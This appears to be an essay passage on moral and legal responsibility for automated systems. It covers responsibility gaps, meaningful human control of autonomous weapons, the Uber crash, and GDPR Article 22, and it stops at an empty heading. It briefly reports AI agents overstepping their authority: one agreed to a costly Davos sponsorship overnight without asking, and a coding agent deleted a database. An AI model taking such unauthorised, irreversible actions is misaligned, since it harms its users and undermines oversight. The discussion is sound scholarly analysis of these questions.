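1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so its makers cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
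3. Its operators often cannot supervise it, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
4. Some of the harm it does is therefore outside anyone's control.
5. It would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for that harm.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias says that statistics on lift performance do not help settle who is responsible.

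That conclusion seems hasty. If the designers of the benefits office's program know roughly what share of its flags will be wrong, they can answer for that rate, because they had months to decide whether it was acceptable. They can't know which claimants will suffer, so they may not be able to answer for each letter. Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which hides the fact that the law can make someone pay for harm nobody could have prevented.

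Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, finds a similar gap in responsibility by ruling out each candidate in turn. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because the officer's order did not determine the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

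Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to fully control but not autonomous enough to be responsible for what they do. But the comparison also supports holding commanders responsible. If a commander sent children into battle, most people would blame the commander for the killings that followed, precisely because the commander had armed people who could not be responsible for using the weapons.

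### Responsible without an alternative

On Matthias's first premise, a person is responsible only if they could have chosen differently. Frankfurt (1969) rejects this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide against it, Black would force him, perhaps with a potion or hypnosis. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concludes that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only when it is the sole reason they acted.

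Something similar could happen in the benefits office. A caseworker reads a file, sees that the claimant owes nothing and approves the debt out of spite. The caseworker does not know that the "reject" button is faulty and would also have sent the debt letter. The caseworker could not have stopped the letter, but the faulty button is no excuse, because it played no part in what happened.

Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's example. David Widerker and Robert Kane asked how Black could know what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes that Jones's choices are determined, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones might still decide otherwise. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example meant to avoid their objections, while *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*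 argues that such stories shouldn't change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view.

If Frankfurt is right, responsibility needs some other kind of control. Fischer (1997) describes it in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, drawing on work with Mark Ravizza. A learner steers a driving-school car to the right, not knowing that the instructor would otherwise have used the second set of controls to turn it right. The learner lacks *regulative control*, the power to make the car go somewhere else, but has *guidance control* because the learner is steering it. People have guidance control of an action when it comes from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that is their own and responds to reasons. The mechanism must recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent way, and in at least some situation it must lead the person to act differently because there is a good reason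 to do so. To have guidance control of a *consequence*, the person's action must also have made a difference to it, leaving aside any backup cause that never came into play.

Supervisors mostly answer for what they fail to do. In one of Fischer's cases, John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that the child will drown one second later whatever he does. Fischer thinks John is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child. Similarly, a caseworker who ignores a debt letter one second before it leaves, too late to stop it, may deserve criticism for not caring, but not for the letter. A supervisor who knows that they can't intervene has even less to answer for. Fischer and Ravizza say that a sailor who knows the rudder is broken, through no fault of his own, becomes "passive" about where the boat goes.

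Tired reviewers are harder to judge because a person who clicks "approve" from habit may not be responding to reasons at all. In that case, it matters how the habit arose. Reviewers who chose to stop reading are responsible for that choice, but if they had too little time to read, the managers who set their workload are more responsible.

Fischer's account oddly implies that John is not responsible for failing to save the child if sharks he doesn't know about would have eaten him on the way. But if the sharks are in a pen, and someone would have released them had he jumped in, he is responsible, because the release never happened. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* sets out an argument that there is no principled difference between the two cases. In the office, the two cases would correspond to a "hold" button that has never worked and one that a program would disable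 as soon as anyone reached for it. It is hard to believe that a lazy caseworker's responsibility for the letter depends on which button the office installed. *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* also argues that Fischer and Ravizza's view conflicts with clear judgements about individual cases. If these critics are right, people are responsible for failing to stop something only if they really could have stopped it.

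The control premise therefore holds for people whose only role is to step in, but not for those who set the process going. Designers choose a threshold for reasons, and the wrong letters depend on that choice. They can be responsible for those letters even if they had no chance to intervene on the day the letters went out, provided they knew or should have known what the threshold would do. A gap remains where careful designers could not have foreseen the harm and nobody could have stopped it in time, but it is much narrower than the one Matthias describes.

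### The moral crumple zone

Even when several people share responsibility, the blame may fall on the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

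On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, and had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors first noted Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* reports, but the system wavered over what she was. Investigators reconstructed what followed:

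| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her earlier path each time |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
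| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

A supervisor who waited for the alert would have had a fifth of a second to react. But investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Her phone was streaming a television programme, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

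The board also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate way to deal with their complacency. Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second delay and had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking were off while Uber's system was running, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019). A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

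In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

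Vasquez would probably have made a difference by paying attention, unlike John on the beach, so she was not an innocent scapegoat. But she was the only person charged, and her task was the kind of uneventful monitoring that, as Bainbridge had warned, people do badly. Uber's managers and engineers had months to reconsider the single operator, the delay and the disabled brakes. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Elish's idea fits how the courts distributed punishment, even though it understates what Vasquez could have done.

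### Whether a gap would matter

Several philosophers think that responsibility gaps are rare, harmless or easy to fill. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that Sparrow is wrong to assume commanders have no control over the harm autonomous weapons do. In his view, a commander who can decide whether to deploy a weapon has control over whether it kills anyone, and can be responsible because they are in command. This answers the claim that nobody is responsible, but it may not settle how much blame the commander deserves, since deciding to send a weapon that has one chance in a million of hitting a school is different from deciding to hit the school.

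*Just War and Robots' Killings* accepts Sparrow's assumptions about just war but rejects his conclusion. It proposes treating weapons more like bridges, for which society sets an acceptable rate of failure. If a weapon fails more often than that, its makers, regulators or users are at fault. If it stays within the limit, a death may be nobody's fault, but people have already decided that the risk was justified. This works only if somebody with the authority to set the limit has done so and checks that weapons stay within it. It also matters who agreed to the risk, since the people a weapon kills by mistake had no say in the limit.

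Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard sees holding people responsible as a flexible practice with several aims, including finding out whose values an action expressed, demanding reasons and changing future behaviour. Usually at least one of these is still possible when another is not. After a coding agent deletes a database, for instance, its user can still demand an explanation from the developer and have the agent corrected. But correcting a program doesn't give a bereaved family anyone to blame, and Sparrow thinks relatives are owed an answer about who was responsible and why.

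In 2022, Peter Königs asked why a responsibility gap would be bad even if it existed. Nobody is responsible for a lightning strike, and people manage with insurance and lightning rods. If autonomous cars killed fewer people than human drivers do, it would be strange to prefer more deaths so that someone could be blamed for each one. That seems right about blame. Unlike lightning, though, a machine is in use because a company chose to deploy it, and the company may take fewer precautions if it can expect to escape the consequences. Insurance also doesn't explain a decision to the people it harmed. Robodebt's recipients needed to know how the department had calculated their debts before they could show that the method was wrong, and compensation years later did not give them that chance.

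Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) points out that control matters even when there is no responsibility gap, meaning that someone can be held responsible, because the right person still needs to have control. A supervisor who lacks the information to judge a system's recommendation does not know when to intervene, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for failing to, even if someone else can.

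### Dividing liability for what an agent does

Courts can't wait for philosophers to agree. Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law doesn't say how to divide the loss among them. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes to do this with Bratman's theory of plans and a detailed log of what the user asked, what the agent did and what the user approved. The court would look for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. It would ask four questions about the harmful step:

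- Had the user set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the step?
- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible, without asking for confirmation?

Yao discusses a case from the *New York Times* in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay for the sponsorship, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as a means the agent chose to reach a goal Heyneman had authorised, and compares the agent to an independent contractor. A client who specifies a result but not how to achieve it is generally not liable for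 the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer might therefore be liable for letting the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the loss if he had knowingly let the agent make payments at its own discretion.

Yao compares an agent that abandons its user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving one's duties to pursue something else. An employer is not liable for what an employee does on a frolic, and Yao would similarly release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

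The comparison with contractors is imperfect, because a human contractor can be held liable for bad methods and an agent can't. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, although neither the developer nor Heyneman chose the sponsorship. This is justified because the developer could have limited the agent's spending long before anyone used it. Liability then depends on that earlier control, so the developer can be liable even if nobody had a chance to intervene during the night.

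In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose examining the agent's features for evidence of human fault. They treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for its makers' care. They then use a graph of causes to divide responsibility among developers, those who adapted the model, deployers and users. This gives courts something to trace, whereas their earlier article stressed how often tracing fails. The safety features are good evidence because people chose them, but the predictions are weaker evidence because a program may predict a result that none of its makers foresaw.

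Both proposals need reliable records, and the companies most likely to face a claim usually keep those records. Yao would let courts count missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging. Courts have not yet tested this rule or the rest of Yao's framework.

Yao also acknowledges the risk of approval fatigue. A log would record each click as an approval, whether or not the user had read the request. If the sponsorship had been the fiftieth request Heyneman approved that evening, the log would still make him look responsible for it. If courts accepted every click as informed consent, tired users would become moral crumple zones, and developers could reduce their own liability by asking for confirmation more often.

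## Meaningful human control, and the test case of weapons

A record that somebody clicked "approve" shows that a person was present, but not that they controlled the system. In 2013, governments were promising to keep people in control without explaining what control required, so campaigners against autonomous weapons asked for *meaningful human control*. Engineers and philosophers now also apply the phrase to cars, surgical robots and decision software. Broadly, it means enough human control to guide what a system does and to keep people answerable for it. People still disagree about how much is enough, and about whether anybody has to be watching when the system acts.

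### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less clear. A 2011 note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

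Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, saw that the minister's promise ruled out very little. Somebody always sets at least some limits on a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control of a kind. Article 36's policy paper of April 2013 proposed that people should have meaningful control over each individual attack, and set out three minimum requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why the system suggested this target.
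- **Action.** An operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

One attack may involve several targets. But Article 36 held that human control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

That November, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave diplomats in Geneva the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information. This person is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without them, but they have no meaningful control over it.

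The phrase caught on partly because people could agree on it while meaning different things. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, they might mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Article 36 (2016) replied to such complaints that it had always offered the phrase to organise debate and had never claimed that the phrase settled it.

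### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory. They began with guidance control, which people have when an action comes from their own deliberation and that deliberation responds to reasons, and extended it to the machines through which people act. On their account, a system must meet two conditions to be under meaningful human control.

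The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Tracking therefore depends partly on what the system would have done in other situations. If a weapon hits a military vehicle with nobody else nearby, whether it was tracking depends on what it would have done if children had been there.

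A system can get the right results without tracking the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to do it perfectly. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, and the program relied on the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

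1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

The term comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. With machines, we may trace it back to somebody else, such as a designer.

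For tracing, a single person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the moral decisions belong to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone is doing what they take to be their job, but each group meets only one requirement, so nobody is in control.

Neither condition requires a person to watch or approve. So an unattended system can be under meaningful human control, while one that waits for a person's approval may not be. Modern airliners are close to the first case, because pilots defer by default to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. In van den Hoven's view, much of a pilot's responsibility comes earlier, in checking that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check possible.

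### The two conditions in the benefits office

The income averaging behind Robodebt shows how a system can fail to track. Because averaging uses only the annual total, it would treat an honest claimant who earned $26,000 before losing a job the same as someone who earned that amount evenly over the year and concealed half of it. Both would be accused of hiding $13,000. Averaging fails in the same way as the program that relied on the snow, and it would still fail to track in a year when everyone accused happened to be guilty.

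Requiring a caseworker to approve each debt helps only if the caseworker can tell the two claimants apart. A caseworker who has 72 seconds per file and sees only the annual total cannot tell them apart.

Now suppose the office obtains payroll records for each fortnight. The program raises a debt only when they contradict the claimant's report, and it passes incomplete or disputed records to a person. A named official has tested the program, knows where it tends to go wrong and expects to answer for its mistakes. Although nobody approves the ordinary debts, this office does better on both conditions. The table adds two mixed cases.

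| Arrangement | Who approves each debt | Does it track? | Can we trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, where managers rely on the caseworker and the caseworker relies on the program | A caseworker | No | No |
| Fortnightly records, with an official who understands the program and answers for it | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Fortnightly records, with a program that no one involved understands any longer | Nobody | Yes | No |
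| Averaging, with an official who knows that it creates false debts but wants the savings | Nobody | Depends on whose reasons count | Yes |

Tracking is a matter of degree, so "yes" here means well enough for the purpose, and somebody has to decide what that is.

The last row shows a difficulty in the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. They accept that such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. By the same reasoning, averaging would have been under the control of any official who understood it and wanted the money. That seems right for assigning blame, but it would not reassure a claimant.

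### Whose reasons count, and what the control is for

Veluwenkamp argues that the theory fails to distinguish two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is the one a person acts on, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. Somebody who carries an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has only the motivating kind. Veluwenkamp thinks systems should track normative reasons, because the underlying theories of responsibility are about those. People with an irresistible addiction act on their motives, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons they have to stop.

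On this reading, averaging fails to track the relevant reasons, whatever the officials wanted, because a claimant owing nothing was a reason not to send the letter. The reading fits the unlawful attack less well. The weapon does not respond to the reasons the commander ought to have followed, yet the commander seems fully in control of it. A defender of the reading could reply that control requires only the capacity to respond to good reasons, and that the commander had this capacity but did not use it.

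Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking can help show who is responsible only if different people can have different reasons. On many versions of consequentialism, everyone has the same reason to bring about the best outcome, so a system that tracks the designer's reasons also tracks the operator's and the minister's.

Other critics doubt that "meaningful human control" is a single concept. Scott Robbins, in *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, warns that researchers may claim to have achieved it when they have achieved something quite different from what others meant by it. Jovana Davidovic thinks people should first say what they want the control for, and finds five common purposes: safety and precision, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent and the stability of institutions. These purposes can require different arrangements. If the benefits office wants accuracy, it may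 do best to buy better data and leave the program alone. If it wants to treat claimants with dignity, somebody may have to listen to them, even when this changes few decisions.

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the theory usable by engineers, and proposed four properties that a system should have:

1. It has explicit limits on the morally significant situations in which it may operate.
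2. The people and the machines in it have compatible pictures of the task and of each other.
3. Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the machines do to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Under the third property, the benefits office could not blame a caseworker for debts the caseworker had no time to review. Under the first, the office would have to decide in advance which claimants the program should not handle, such as those with irregular earnings.

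*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Calvert, 2025) combines work on weapons, cars and healthcare into nine principles. The main one distinguishes *proximal* control, by people close to the machine's operation, from *distal* control, by designers, regulators and society. Both can improve after a system enters service, as users gain experience and designers send out updates. Calvert also requires backups in case control fails, which the original theory did not.

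The framework helps identify people a designer might forget, but its breadth is also a weakness. A diagram in which "society" exerts control can make almost any system look controlled. Calvert leaves each field to work out how much influence is enough, and acknowledges that tracking is harder to represent in the framework than tracing.

The engineer Mary Cummings argues that, since people make mistakes too, governments should certify weapons that perform a task better than people do, instead of insisting on human control of each use. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of distal control. That may be true, but it leaves open whether control exercised so far in advance is enough.

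### Whether control has to be live

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, holds that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda disagrees, arguing that commanders who properly follow procedures such as NATO's when they plan an attack and choose a weapon will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended. If a commander uses one elsewhere, we can trace the harm to that decision.

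Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something without being near it in space or time, but they doubt that following today's procedures would be enough for control. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to judge before releasing an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance that the enemy will take it over, and whether the general's staff could switch it off at once. A general who cannot judge these things may follow every procedure and still fail the tracing condition.

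The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to ensure that they hit only lawful targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack if circumstances change. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that attackers can sometimes meet these duties by relying on an autonomous weapon, while other cases may need a great deal of direct human involvement. Because of the duty to cancel, someone who commits to an attack in advance can reasonably rely on such a weapon only if they have good grounds to think that nothing important will change, or if the weapon will detect such a change.

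Article 36 describes existing artillery shells, called sensor-fused shells, that search an area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. After firing, the gunners have no further control over what the shell hits. Even so, Article 36 accepts that a commander can be expected to know what else is in the area if it is small and fixed and the time is short.

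A commander has much less control over what a weapon hits if it searches for a long time. Suppose a commander checks that an area is clear, and a civilian vehicle enters it every ten minutes on average. A shell that searches for 30 seconds has about a 5 per cent chance of finding a civilian vehicle that has arrived since the check. A drone that waits there for six hours would encounter about 36. The commander may take equal care over both orders, but the order to launch the drone determines far less of what will happen.

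Defences against missiles fired at a ship are the best case for upstream control. People can limit the system in advance to objects flying towards the ship at a missile's speed, which few other things do, and a person asked to approve each shot might be too late. But such limits depend on the machine's ability to recognise what falls within them. In 2003, American Patriot batteries, which also defend against missiles, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

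Drones in Ukraine fall between the two positions. Many lose their radio link to jamming as they approach a target, so some now let the operator select a target on the screen and then fly the last stretch on their own. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar wrote that this autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The operator may be unable to call off the final approach, but still chose the specific target moments earlier, which no person would do for a drone that searches for its own targets.

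Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose, in Calvert's summary, rules that would set the kind of human control according to the mission, the place and how the weapon works, rather than a single standard for all weapons. Under *boxed autonomy*, a person confines the weapon to set limits. Under *supervised autonomy*, a person monitors it throughout and can step in. Under *denied autonomy*, a person controls every critical event.

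The control premise is therefore too strong if it requires that a person always be able to intervene in real time. An earlier decision can be enough if tight limits keep the important facts from changing before the machine acts. If important facts emerge only after that decision, control depends on a person or a machine that can take account of them.

### Twenty seconds for each target

No limit on area or time can settle whether a particular man is a fighter. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an account by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham of how the Israeli army had decided this in Gaza. Six anonymous intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that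 officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. One described the human role as "a stamp of approval".

The Israeli military denied this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Outsiders have not been able to examine the records that could settle the matter.

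If the officers are right, one person could have approved the entire list in about 26 eight-hour days. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the program right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been mistakes, though the officers did not say that the army attacked everyone on the list. Some of the people the program wrongly marked were police or civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, and others had acquired a militant's old phone. Checking that the target was a man would catch almost none of these errors. Even an unbiased reviewer can learn very little about a stranger in 20 seconds, and automation bias might have made the officers less critical still.

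The reported process therefore fails to track the facts that matter most, although a person approved every target. It meets Article 36's requirement for action but not its requirement for information. The tracing condition, however, may be met. If senior officers approved the program knowing roughly how often it was wrong, they understood it well enough to answer for it, and there may be no responsibility gap. But being able to hold them responsible would not have helped a civil defence worker whom the program had marked by mistake.

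A slower check can catch mistakes. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using commercial AI to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which it could compare with its own targeting systems. One intelligence officer told the agency about a spreadsheet titled "finals" that was attached to several people's files, in some cases as the only incriminating evidence. It listed about 1,000 school students due to sit an exam. The officer read the document and recognised the mistake.

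Other armed forces also want to choose targets faster. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps soldiers select targets. With it, about 20 people could do targeting work that took some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, and the corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If those 20 people shared the work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds, the same as each file in the benefits office. NATO bought a version of the system in 2025.

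By November 2026, armed forces had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Weapons that also choose their targets seem much rarer. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread. Armed forces seldom disclose how long anyone spends considering a target, so it is hard to know how many AI-assisted weapons leave people a real chance to intervene.

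### Why governments disagree about "meaningful"

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. People therefore exercise most of their control before an attack begins, by designing and reviewing the weapon and setting its limits.

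Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy uses its own wording, rejecting systems that attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, campaigners welcomed the recognition that there is a line to draw but complained that the policy lacked detail.

The choice of adjective affects who judges whether there is enough human control. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. That flexibility leaves the decision largely to the armed force concerned. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum standard that outsiders could apply, and it might come to require a live operator. That requirement would rule out some weapons that must work when the enemy jams their radio link, or faster than anyone could approve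 a shot. Russia has argued in the same talks that each state should decide what form human control takes.

Governments and campaigners also want control for different purposes. The United States emphasises carrying out the commander's intentions, which a machine might sometimes do more accurately than a soldier, while Article 36 emphasises moral judgement. The law forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, but no formula specifies how much harm is too much. In Article 36's view, a machine that applied a fixed threshold would replace the judgement the law requires, however accurate its sensors were.

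Since 2023, a group of government experts has had the task of drafting elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

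The draft became weaker before the group adopted it that month. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that in the last 15 hours of talks they deleted language requiring "predictable and reliable" operation. The *Post* relied on anonymous sources. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

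Support for some international action was broad, and 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiations, and most wanted a binding agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty campaigner's viewpoint. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both expressions, and by half past three the delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

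The states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News, but the Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin before the end of 2026. Any member state can still block the result in 2028.

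## What the law requires when a machine decides

Many governments already have laws about machines that decide on loans, jobs and benefits, although they have given themselves until 2028 to agree on an instrument about autonomous weapons. These laws give the person affected a right to human intervention, or require the organisation that uses the machine to provide for it. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

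### The word "solely"

The article describes a right but works as a ban, so people don't have to invoke it. An organisation may let a machine decide only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

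Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the program in the hypothetical benefits office issues debts by itself, the article applies. If a caseworker has to press "approve" first, the office can say that a person made the decision, and the claimant may lose the right to ask for human intervention. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a human approval step that involves as little review as possible.

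European regulators' guidelines say that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A caseworker who approves a decision without reading it is still in the loop on Baum and Laux's definition, but the decision would still fall under Article 22.

### A score that decides the loan

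A decision can also fall outside the rules if two organisations share it. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

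The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had a right to an explanation from the lender, which could not give one, but not from the company that produced the score, which could. The court saw this as a way of circumventing Article 22. On this reasoning, the article can still apply to the score when a bank employee signs the refusal.

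The court applied the law at the point where the outcome was effectively settled, which is consistent with the relocation premise. But the result depended on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a bank refused 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score would plainly determine the outcome. The score would still matter a great deal if the bank read those applicants' payslips and refused 60, but the judgment does not settle whether that would be enough for the law to apply to the score.

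### Two reviewers in Kraków

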